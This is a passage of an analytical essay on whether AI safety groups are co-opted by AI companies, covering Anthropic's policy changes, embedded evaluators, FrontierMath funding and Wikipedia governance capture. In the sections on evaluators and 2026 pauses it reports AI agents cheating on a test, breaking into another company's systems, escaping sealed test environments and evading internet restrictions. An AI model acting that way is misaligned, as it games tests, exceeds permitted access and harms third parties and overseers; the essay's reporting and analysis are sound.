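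Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if competitors didn't follow. But he accepts that people could easily think the company had bound itself to stop, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

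Some critics claim too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted on LessWrong's copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said he had never had the faintest confidence in the policy and asked readers to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A reader asked where he had said so beforehand. An empty policy would also not have produced the safeguards Karnofsky describes. When another critic published a long list of Anthropic's broken assurances in 2025, Richard Ngo said the evidence was worth collecting but objected that "untrustworthy" meant little without a comparison to other companies. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares.

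Anthropic mainly attributes the change to competition. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A week earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) had reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits. The leaders may sincerely have thought the change would reduce risk, but it also removed a rule that could have made them lose the race. No law prevented the change, and the community could not enforce the rule.

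The new version includes some of what critics had asked for. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside reviewers may publish their disagreements. Anthropic also promises that no agreement with staff will stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In place of a promise about Anthropic's future actions, the community got more information about what the company is doing.

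### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei offered outsiders much closer access to Anthropic. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", he committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work there with much the same access as employees. They would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Altman promised the same on 12 September.

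The title is close to that of "Pacing the Frontier", a staff letter from July. The letter may have helped bring the subject to Amodei's attention, though it contained no concessions or promises from the companies. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) links his essay to researchers who had left Anthropic and spoken about existential threats. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had also had serious accidents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, and how Anthropic's models escaped sealed test environments and got into other organisations' systems.

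Incidents and pressure from staff explain the pledges better than the White House accord of 29 September, in which the companies agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators. The accord came too late to explain them, and it is voluntary. But a company that expects regulation also gains by showing it can supervise itself.

Anthropic has delivered a good deal since then. It named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see users' data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds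 of confidential information.

Accenture is a less convincing judge because Anthropic pays it directly and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. As Tom's Guide notes, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI has been slower. In October it fired three employees for mishandling confidential information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hoped it would be a first step.

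In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks even the full version would be inadequate. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR also has few staff and works from the Constellation research centre, alongside some AI company employees. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

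These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. However, the companies could make their pledges quickly only because the community had spent years building groups able to do the work. If METR publishes something that embarrasses Anthropic and the company fixes the problem, the community will have changed what the company does, beyond getting it to listen. Anthropic could instead end METR's access, but at least everyone would see that.

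### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Many people had thought no leading company would do this. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

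In September an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a broader pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

Incidents explain these pauses much better than the community's campaigns do. The companies had lost control of their own agents, and a repeat could have brought lawsuits, regulation or a worse attack. On Gamson's grid the pauses look most like pre-emption, because the companies slowed down without accepting anyone's right to demand it. But the community did help establish what had happened. METR and Redwood Research documented the attack on Hugging Face, so the company was not the only source of information about it.

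Karnofsky had written in February that a policy like the RSP would not make any leading AI company slow down much on its own. The pauses weaken the claim that competition makes any pause impossible, since OpenAI held back its largest training run while its rivals were still free to run theirs. They don't prove Karnofsky wrong, because they were mostly short and followed accidents.

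## Signs of co-optation and how to read them

A nonprofit that praises an AI company's safety work may have examined the work and liked it, or it may be captured, meaning it can no longer criticize or otherwise act against the company. Outsiders can rarely tell which from the praise alone. They have to look for behavior that is more common in captured groups than in groups that agree with the company. Much of the evidence people cite, such as friendships, shared offices and similar opinions, is too weak for this because it is also common among honest allies.

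### What a single sign is worth

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a nonprofit is captured and a 70 per cent chance that it merely agrees with the company. Out of 1,000 such nonprofits, 300 would be captured. She then learns that the nonprofit's staff often go to the company's parties. If this is true of 80 per cent of captured groups and 50 per cent of agreeing ones, it is true of 240 captured groups and 350 agreeing ones. The chance that this nonprofit is captured rises only to 240 in 590, or about 41 per cent.

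Suppose she had learned instead that the company rewrote the conclusions of the nonprofit's last report. If 40 per cent of captured groups and 5 per cent of agreeing ones would allow that, the chance rises to 120 in 155, or about 77 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show why a rare sign can be worth more than a common one:

| Sign | Captured groups that show it | Agreeing groups that show it | Chance of capture if she sees it | Chance if she doesn't |
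|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff go to the company's parties | 240 of 300 | 350 of 700 | 41% | 15% |
| Company rewrites conclusions | 120 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 77% | 21% |

The last column is easy to forget. Most captured groups in this example never let the company rewrite anything, so finding no rewrites should reassure her only a little.

Her conclusion also depends on how suspicious she was to begin with. Someone who began with a 5 per cent suspicion would reach about 30 per cent after learning of the rewritten report, and someone who began at 70 per cent would reach about 95. Two honest people can therefore see the same evidence, reason correctly and still disagree about the nonprofit.

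If she saw both signs and they were unrelated, the chance would be about 85 per cent. But they are probably related, because people who meet at parties are more likely to show each other drafts. A long list of ties between the same few people may amount to only one or two pieces of evidence.

### Six signs

Nobody has a list of captured AI safety groups from which to count real rates, so these ratings are judgements:

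| Sign | Innocent explanation | How well it separates capture from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed ties | Carelessness or a confidentiality clause | Fairly well, if the group knew people would care |
| Findings delayed or softened | Ordinary checking and editing | Very well, if someone can compare the drafts |
| Criticism aimed only at rival companies | The rivals may be worse | Moderately, if the rivals did the same thing |
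| Critics losing grants or invitations | Funders reject many applicants | Poorly in one case, better across many |
| An agenda that shifts after the money arrives | The money paid for work the group already wanted to do | Moderately |
| Staff who can't say what would make them object | They have never thought about it | Poorly, but asking costs nothing |

Softened findings are the best sign of co-optation, because a group that honestly agrees with a company has little reason to hide its own results. They are also the hardest sign to see from outside. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares technology companies with the tobacco industry, cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Without the leak, readers would have seen only positive papers. Delays in publishing are more ambiguous, since a responsible tester may wait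 two months for a company to fix a security hole. It helps to know how long the same tester waits when the bad news concerns someone else.

An honest ally may have as many ties to a company as a captured group does, but it has less reason to hide them. Sometimes the company insists on secrecy, as OpenAI did with its non-disparagement agreements. The group still chose to accept that condition, but perhaps because it thought the work was worth it. A tie that the group discloses voluntarily is hardly a sign of capture, though it may be a serious conflict of interest.

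A group that thinks Anthropic is the most careful company will criticise OpenAI more often, so the useful comparison is between its responses to similar offences. If both companies weaken a safety rule in the same month and the group condemns only OpenAI, its general opinion of the companies doesn't explain the difference very well.

A critic who loses a grant may have written a poor application, so the loss is stronger evidence of retaliation when the funding had been steady and stopped soon after the criticism. Abdalla and Abdalla give an example from the tobacco industry. Imperial Tobacco had regularly supported an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty, but it withheld the money after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

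The order of events is good evidence about who set a group's agenda, but it can mislead. A group that changes course after receiving a grant may have wanted to for years and found a donor who agreed. A group may also change course first in order to attract a donor, as the NAACP did with the Garland Fund. In such cases, letters and drafts are more reliable than dates.

Anyone can check for the last sign by asking a group's staff what the company would have to do before they opposed it in public. Joe Carlsmith gave a partial answer before he joined Anthropic, when he named losing his freedom to write in public as a reason to leave. Many sincere people couldn't answer as precisely, and a captured group could prepare a fluent reply. But a written answer becomes more useful if the event it describes happens, because outsiders can then see whether the group acts.

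### How other fields measure bias

Medical researchers have a better method than looking for signs in one organisation at a time. They collect many studies, group them by funder, and compare the results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that this works because most clinical trial reports name their funders and trials in the same area are often similar enough to compare.

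The best-known summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, which between them compared more than 8,000 trials. It expresses most of its findings as risk ratios, where 1 means no difference between studies that a manufacturer sponsored and the rest:

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
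| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be useful. The figure for agreement is based on only six papers, but it suggests that some of the bias enters when people write up sound results.

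The standard checks didn't explain the difference. Cochrane found that sponsored studies assigned patients as fairly as other studies, reported their results as completely, and were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). A sponsor can follow all these rules and still choose a question that it expects to favor its product. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, told Medical Xpress (2017) that there was no validated way to detect these "subtle but systematic biases".

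Capture can therefore be very hard to spot in a single report, even when the bias matters a great deal across the field. If 30 per cent of trials had industry sponsors and someone read a favourable conclusion with the sponsor's name removed, a ratio of 1.34 would raise the chance that the trial was sponsored only to about 36 per cent.

The comparison can also mislead because sponsors choose which products to test. A company that puts only its most promising drugs through expensive trials will get more good results without distorting any of them. Among the most cited trials of 2019 to 2022, 92 per cent of those with only industry funding favoured the sponsor, compared with 80 per cent of those that combined industry and other funding, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Mixed funding may have restrained the sponsors or gone to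 riskier ideas.

Sponsors don't always want a flattering result. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that, in animal research on these cholesterol-lowering drugs, industry-sponsored studies estimated smaller benefits than other studies did. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. One plausible reason is that a company about to spend heavily on human trials needs accurate estimates for its own decisions but still wants to encourage outsiders. An AI company has similar motives when it tests a new model.

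To measure industry's reach among academics who study AI, Abdalla and Abdalla checked which computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had received money from a list of large technology companies that included OpenAI. Where they could find out, 52 per cent had received direct funding, and 84 per cent had some financial tie when past jobs, internships and support during graduate study were included. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the figures were 58 and 97 per cent.

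The 97 per cent figure is based on only 33 people, 32 of whom had a tie. Another 16 ethics authors hadn't published enough about their funding to classify, and if none of them had a tie, the figure would fall to 65 per cent. Direct funding was just as common among professors who worked on AI in general, at 58 per cent for both groups, so there is no sign that companies singled out those who wrote about ethics. All four universities are rich and famous, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them.

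A larger problem is that they counted ties without comparing what the funded and unfunded professors wrote, so the count can't show whether funding affected their work. Their broadest measure would also include an internship like the one Mohamed Abdalla once had at Google, which evidently didn't keep him from writing the paper. They don't claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, since proof of the tobacco industry's intentions came out only through lawsuits. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) found in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* that language researchers relied heavily on companies' models and datasets, but said this didn't prove capture. They thought capture exceedingly difficult to prove without evidence of intent or of what would have happened otherwise.

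AI safety could borrow the medical method by comparing how funded and independent groups judge the same models. But researchers would need about 130 studies on each side to detect a gap as large as that between 60 and 76 per cent with the usual statistical confidence. The field has far fewer independent evaluations of comparable models, so for now people have to judge individual cases, of which FrontierMath is one of the hardest.

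### FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Its largest listed donor, Coefficient Giving, has granted it about $48 million since 2022. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that it kept unpublished so that companies couldn't train their models on them. Leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25 per cent, as Fortune (2025) reported.

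The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without explaining what the support was. In January one of Epoch's contractors revealed in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had known nothing about OpenAI's role.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out its arrangement with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the questions and would see all the solutions except those to 50 problems, which Epoch would hold back to test models independently. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch could have told all the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them.

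Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments on the LessWrong post and said Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians non-negotiable. He also said that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems. His apology was misleading about the main safeguard, the held-back problems, because he wrote as though they were already in use. Epoch's lead mathematician had just said on Reddit that Epoch was still developing them. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce, pointed out the discrepancy.

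Some of the mathematicians who worked on FrontierMath had probably thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI. One commenter explained that the benchmark could help OpenAI even if the company kept its promise, because a company that can run a test whenever it likes can try it on many small models and keep whichever changes raise the score. Another commenter thought the public benefit of knowing AI's capabilities outweighed this advantage to OpenAI. The economist Paul Romer was less forgiving, and wrote of the "collapse" of FrontierMath in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

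The critics were making two separate charges, that OpenAI could cheat on the test and that Epoch had lost its independence. The first has a fairly direct check. A model that had trained on the answers should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on those Epoch held back. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give these results, where Tier 4 is the hardest set:

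| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

OpenAI's models did worse on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. GPT-5.4 Pro did somewhat better on the easier-tier problems for which OpenAI had the answers, but Epoch says neither of that model's differences is statistically significant. The held-back Tier 4 problems may be easier. Epoch could check this by comparing the scores of models from rival companies, which had access to neither set. These results also concern later models, so they can't settle how OpenAI got its score for o3.

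The best evidence on Epoch's independence came in April 2025, when it tested OpenAI's released version of o3. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published a lower score than OpenAI had claimed. BusinessGhana puts Epoch's score at about 10 per cent and adds that the difference doesn't mean OpenAI lied. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, and OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different set of problems. Still, if Epoch had been captured, it could have withheld its score or delayed publishing it.

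The arithmetic from the nonprofit example can combine these two events. Suppose 40 per cent of captured groups and 10 per cent of agreeing ones would have hidden the tie for so long. A 30 per cent suspicion of capture then rises to about 63 per cent. If 30 per cent of captured groups and 80 per cent of agreeing ones would have published the lower score, the suspicion then falls to about 39 per cent. Someone could reasonably choose different rates, but only implausible ones would justify ignoring either event.

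Epoch has since become much more open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's own page, states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It also reports that Epoch found and corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and says Epoch looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners. Having several clients makes Epoch less dependent on any one company, but not less dependent on the industry. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, which is another conflict of interest.

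Epoch takes no position on AI policy, so OpenAI had no opponent there to co-opt. The episode looks like a serious conflict of interest that Epoch handled badly, but the evidence of capture is weak. The mathematicians have the strongest complaint, because they didn't know OpenAI was the client and so couldn't refuse the work.

### When the accusation is a weapon

A charge of capture can do damage even if it is false, and AI companies and their political allies make such charges too. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Sacks was replying to an essay by Anthropic co-founder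 Jack Clark about his own fears of AI. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

The charge fits Stigler's theory of regulation, and a company could exaggerate a danger to get rules that keep competitors out. But Anthropic drew the charge mainly by supporting SB 53, a California law that requires safety reports from large AI companies. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, notes that no other major AI company endorsed it. A rule that applies to large developers is a poor way to burden small ones. Zeff also observes that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government. Sacks had interests as an investor and Clark had shares, but neither fact refutes what they said.

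OpenAI made a different accusation that autumn. Elon Musk had sued the company over its departure from its nonprofit mission, and several nonprofits also opposed its plan to restructure. OpenAI suspected that Musk or another competitor was behind the nonprofits. It sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to at least seven of its critics, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

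Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy served him a subpoena from OpenAI. According to his account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, the company asked for all his private communications about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, heard about his subpoena from a roommate, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

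Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating. He also told critics that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, The Decoder reports. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, so OpenAI's suspicion wasn't absurd, though Encode says Musk isn't involved in the group. But a demand for donation records could have answered the funding question, and Calvin's messages about a California bill were much less relevant to it.

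The groups' own record was also evidence against the claim that they were fronts for Musk. Johnston had publicly said that Musk ran his AI company, xAI, so badly that OpenAI looked saintly beside it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another AI safety nonprofit, told Zeff that much of the community was quite critical of xAI. A front for Musk would presumably have spared his company, so checking whether a group criticises only its alleged backer's rivals can also help clear the group.

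According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, complained that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". Her question was fair, but OpenAI was badly placed to ask it because, less than a year earlier, its contract had kept Epoch from saying who was funding FrontierMath.

Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas frightened people. Many nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously, and Johnston said insurers had refused to cover his group because of the publicity. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying "this doesn't seem great". The pressure was closer to coercion than co-optation, but it could weaken opposition just as well. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons charity leaders are uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation, which now has a great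 deal of money to give them.

Later events can make such a suspicion look right by accident. The San Francisco Foundation, which also received a subpoena, was at odds with OpenAI in 2025. In 2026 it announced $50 million from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. The money was for local charities and came after the quarrel, but someone looking for a conspiracy could call it a reward.

### A charge that can fail

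People can defend almost any accusation of capture by reinterpreting the evidence against it. If a group agrees with a company, the accuser can say it has been bought, and if it criticises the company, that the criticism is only there to make the arrangement look respectable. The accuser can also treat a denial as what a captured group would say, and silence as proof that someone has silenced it. During the argument over FrontierMath, a comment in bruce's thread summed up OpenAI's relations with effective altruism as "first funding, then talent, then PR, and now this." Some of that is true, but almost anything Epoch did next would probably have fitted the list.

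An accuser who counts both criticism and silence as proof is only repeating the opinion he started with, as the nonprofit example shows. The observer's suspicion rises from 30 to 41 per cent if the staff go to parties and falls to 15 per cent if they don't. She puts the chance that they go at 59 per cent, so the weighted average of the two results is 30 per cent, the same as her initial suspicion. If she would become more suspicious whatever she saw, she should have been more suspicious before she looked.

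A group's supporters make the same mistake if they treat every criticism of a company as proof of independence and every silence as a sign that there was nothing to criticise, because then neither could count as evidence of co-optation.

An accuser can make a charge of co-optation testable by naming what the group can no longer do, comparing it with a similar group that lacks the tie, and giving a date by which the difference should appear. The member who made three predictions about Anthropic's money did most of this. OpenAI's suspicion about Musk could also be checked against payment records, but the company was wrong to demand so much else. Sacks could have predicted that Anthropic would support only rules that cost its smaller rivals more than itself, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 would then have been evidence against him.

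A critic who still suspects Epoch could predict that, over its next 20 evaluations, it will take longer to publish disappointing scores for OpenAI's models than for Google's or Anthropic's. The critic should measure the delay from the day Epoch finishes each test, because companies give it access at different times, so Epoch would have to publish the dates it finished. If the delays turned out alike, the critic would have to drop that charge. He could still say that Epoch avoids running tests that might embarrass OpenAI, but that accusation would need its own prediction.

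## Designing a forum's moderation, votes and membership

Signs of capture usually appear only after a group has begun to change, so the people who run a forum have reason to look for rules that make capture harder. The closest thing to an experiment on such rules happened on Wikipedia, where a small group controlled the Croatian edition for about a decade, but nobody took over three other editions that use the same software and almost the same language.

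### The Croatian Wikipedia

The Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias all began in 2002 or 2003. Each has its own administrators, volunteers who can delete pages and block users. From about 2011 to 2020, a group of administrators on the Croatian Wikipedia slanted articles towards the far right and blocked editors who objected. Between 2017 and 2020, for example, the article on Jasenovac called it a collection and labour camp. Croatia's fascist regime had run Jasenovac as a concentration and extermination camp during the Second World War.

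Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, asked why only the Croatian edition of Wikipedia was captured. In 2022 they interviewed 15 people: five who worked on the Croatian edition, four on the Serbian, one on the English, and five with roles across many editions. They labelled the transcripts line by line, grouped the labels into themes, and arrived at three explanations.

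One factor is how much a Wikipedia edition is worth to someone who wants to control it. The Croatian and Serbian editions were each read on about four million devices a month, the Serbo-Croatian on two million and the Bosnian on one million. Few people consider themselves speakers of Serbo-Croatian, and one editor called that edition a place for outcasts, so nationalists had little to gain from controlling it. This could explain why the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions escaped capture, but not why the Serbian one did.

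Newcomers could gain office more easily on the Serbian edition. One of its founders recalled that at first anyone who kept editing for a month became an administrator, and after two months a bureaucrat, who can appoint administrators. On the Croatian edition, the founders drifted away between 2005 and 2007, and their successors made it hard for newcomers to gain office. For a time one man was practically the only active bureaucrat. Another opened private channels on Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed on its positions before presenting them to everyone else. He also installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, who can see technical data showing whether several accounts belong to one person. One of these checkusers later fabricated such data.

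The third explanation is that the two editions had different rules. The Serbian edition had a written procedure for removing administrators, while the Croatian page on administrators still gave none in June 2021. An editor compared the old Croatian administrators to medieval lords and everyone else to serfs. To vote in the Serbian edition's administrator elections, a member also needed an account at least three months old and a certain number of recent edits. This made it harder to win with sockpuppets, extra accounts that one person secretly controls, which the Croatian group often used.

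Members of Croatian Wikipedia had complained since about 2007. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, Croatian editors tried several times to take back control from the group running the edition and failed. Others stopped editing, which left the group with less opposition. The capture ended only when people from outside the edition joined the effort. In November 2020, after a discussion open to members of every edition, Wikipedia banned the group's leader, Kubura, from all of them.

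The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, then commissioned a report from an outside expert. According to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), the report recommended rebuilding the edition's own government, choosing administrators jointly with the sister editions, and considering merging with the Serbo-Croatian edition. The expert warned that the banned administrators might come back under new names. He also thought the case exposed a significant weakness in how Wikipedia as a whole deals with an edition that has gone wrong.

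Kharazian and colleagues' explanations are plausible, but they come mainly from people who opposed the takeover. Two former administrators who reportedly played key roles didn't answer interview requests, and none of the three researchers speaks the languages fluently. The Serbian edition was also larger and more politically mixed (one editor put it at about half liberals and half right-wingers). With only two similar targets to compare, nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

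The Serbian edition has also become a less convincing example of resistance. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, report that on 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned six of the edition's prominent editors, at least three of them administrators, without giving reasons. Bluerasberry and colleagues think complaints about nationalist bias probably influenced the decision, but an experienced Serbian editor told them that the six had mixed politics and didn't seem to act together. By then the edition had only 11 active administrators for 713,000 articles. If a faction was gaining influence, the edition's early openness had not protected it permanently.

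### Why groups close up

The Croatian edition was an extreme case of a common pattern. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested Michels's iron law on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia, most of them far smaller than Wikipedia, using every edit from 2004 to April 2010. A one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of contributors was associated with 19% lower odds that a wiki would add an administrator. If they used natural logarithms, one unit means growth of about 2.7 times, and a wiki with ten times as many contributors as another would have about 38% lower odds.

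Administrators also undid more of their experienced colleagues' work as a wiki grew, even after Shaw and Hill allowed for how much those colleagues wrote. The administrators may have been protecting their position, or bigger wikis may have more disputes to settle. Some of the wikis stayed fairly democratic, and Shaw and Hill left the reasons for later research.

In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman (1972) criticised her own movement, women's liberation, for idealising groups without leaders or structure. She argued that any group that meets for long "will inevitably structure itself in some fashion". If it has no formal structure, friends who talk between meetings end up running it, and the other members can't remove them because they hold no official power. Psych Safety's *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* lists her remedies, which include delegating authority by vote, rotating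 tasks, and giving everyone access to information.

Her description fits the Croatian administrators' private channels well, and also much of AI safety, where people form opinions of one another in shared offices and at parties before anyone posts on a forum.

The anarchist Cathy Levine replied to Freeman's essay in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974), which defended small, loose groups and called the essay destructive. Formal rules can also serve a clique. The Croatian administrators cited a policy against hate speech when they blocked an editor for pointing out their far-right bias. One former editor said the administrators repeatedly deleted additions on gay and transgender subjects on the pretext of faults in language or style.

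### Two views of moderators

In LessWrong's first months, Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case for strong moderators in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*. He argued that because anyone can join or leave an online community, if nobody removes tiresome people, the best members enjoy the place less and leave, which makes it worse for those who remain. Moderators who wait until an offence is undeniable therefore act too late. He had seen rationalist communities die because members trusted their moderators too little.

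He wanted LessWrong's readers to vote down bad comments. Some hesitated because they feared they were only punishing an opinion they disliked. He told them that the comment really would be bad at least nine times out of ten.

That figure was a guess, and even if it is right, the harm depends on which posts are mistakenly downvoted. Suppose readers cast 1,000 downvotes and 100 are mistaken. The mistakes do little harm if they are spread over every subject, but if 60 of them are on criticism of AI companies, the critics may conclude that they aren't welcome. Richard Ngo has said that his strong downvote of an early post about the companies was a mistake of this kind.

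Nathan Schneider, a media scholar in Colorado, thinks moderators are generally too powerful. He calls the usual arrangement "implicit feudalism", because the software gives administrators nearly absolute power and gives members no way to vote them out. In *Governable Spaces*, he compares this with his mother's neighbourhood garden club, which has eight pages of bylaws and elects its president. When members disagree, they can look up what to do. When he ran an email group of 500 people, the software had no elections, juries or template for bylaws. He could have organised a vote himself, but nothing would have obliged him to respect the result.

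Yudkowsky and Schneider both describe real failures, and they could agree that moderators should remove spam and abuse quickly. They differ more over what should restrain a moderator who removes the wrong things. In *Admins, mods, and benevolent dictators for life* (2022), Schneider writes that competition between these small fiefdoms is the main check on them. Competition works tolerably for a hobby with twenty rival forums but badly in AI safety, which has three main forums, two run by the same team, and where a researcher who leaves may lose touch with employers and funders. On the Croatian Wikipedia, leaving made things worse. An AI safety forum therefore needs checks that members can use without leaving.

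### What each rule stops and what it invites

Most rules that make one kind of attack harder make another easier:

| Rule | Makes harder | Makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting votes by reputation | Swamping a vote with new accounts | Controlling a vote through a few veterans |
| Admitting members by invitation | Flooding the forum with poor or coordinated posts | Keeping out people who disagree |
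| Limiting moderators' terms | Holding power for decades | Rigging elections |
| Publishing moderators' decisions | Removing critics quietly | Harassing moderators over each decision |
| Allowing appeals to outsiders | Banning critics unfairly | Wearing moderators down with complaints |
| Letting insiders post anonymously | Punishing employees who speak up | Posing as an ordinary member |

On LessWrong, a new account's strong vote is worth one point, and a strong vote from a member with 10,000 karma is worth nine. Five such members can therefore outvote someone who opens 40 accounts to bury a post, but if a company hired those five, they could also outvote 40 honest newcomers.

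One compromise, based on the Serbian rule for elections, is to set a qualification for voting and then count every vote equally. The 40 new accounts couldn't vote, and the five veterans would have one vote each. An attacker could still prepare accounts in advance, but would have to keep 40 of them active for months without a moderator noticing.

Neither system stops real people from voting on instruction. In June 2026 the English Wikipedia banned Larry Sanger, one of its two founders, because he had publicised his proposal for more diverse viewpoints to 93,000 followers on X. Hassan's *A Wikipedia founder is barred from editing articles on the site* reports that members treated this as canvassing outsiders to sway an internal vote. An AI company with thousands of employees could canvass them in a staff chat that no moderator can see. Moderators can look for odd voting patterns afterwards.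 According to LessWrong's *LW Moderation*, the site's moderators did so in 2014 and banned a user for harassing others with mass downvotes.

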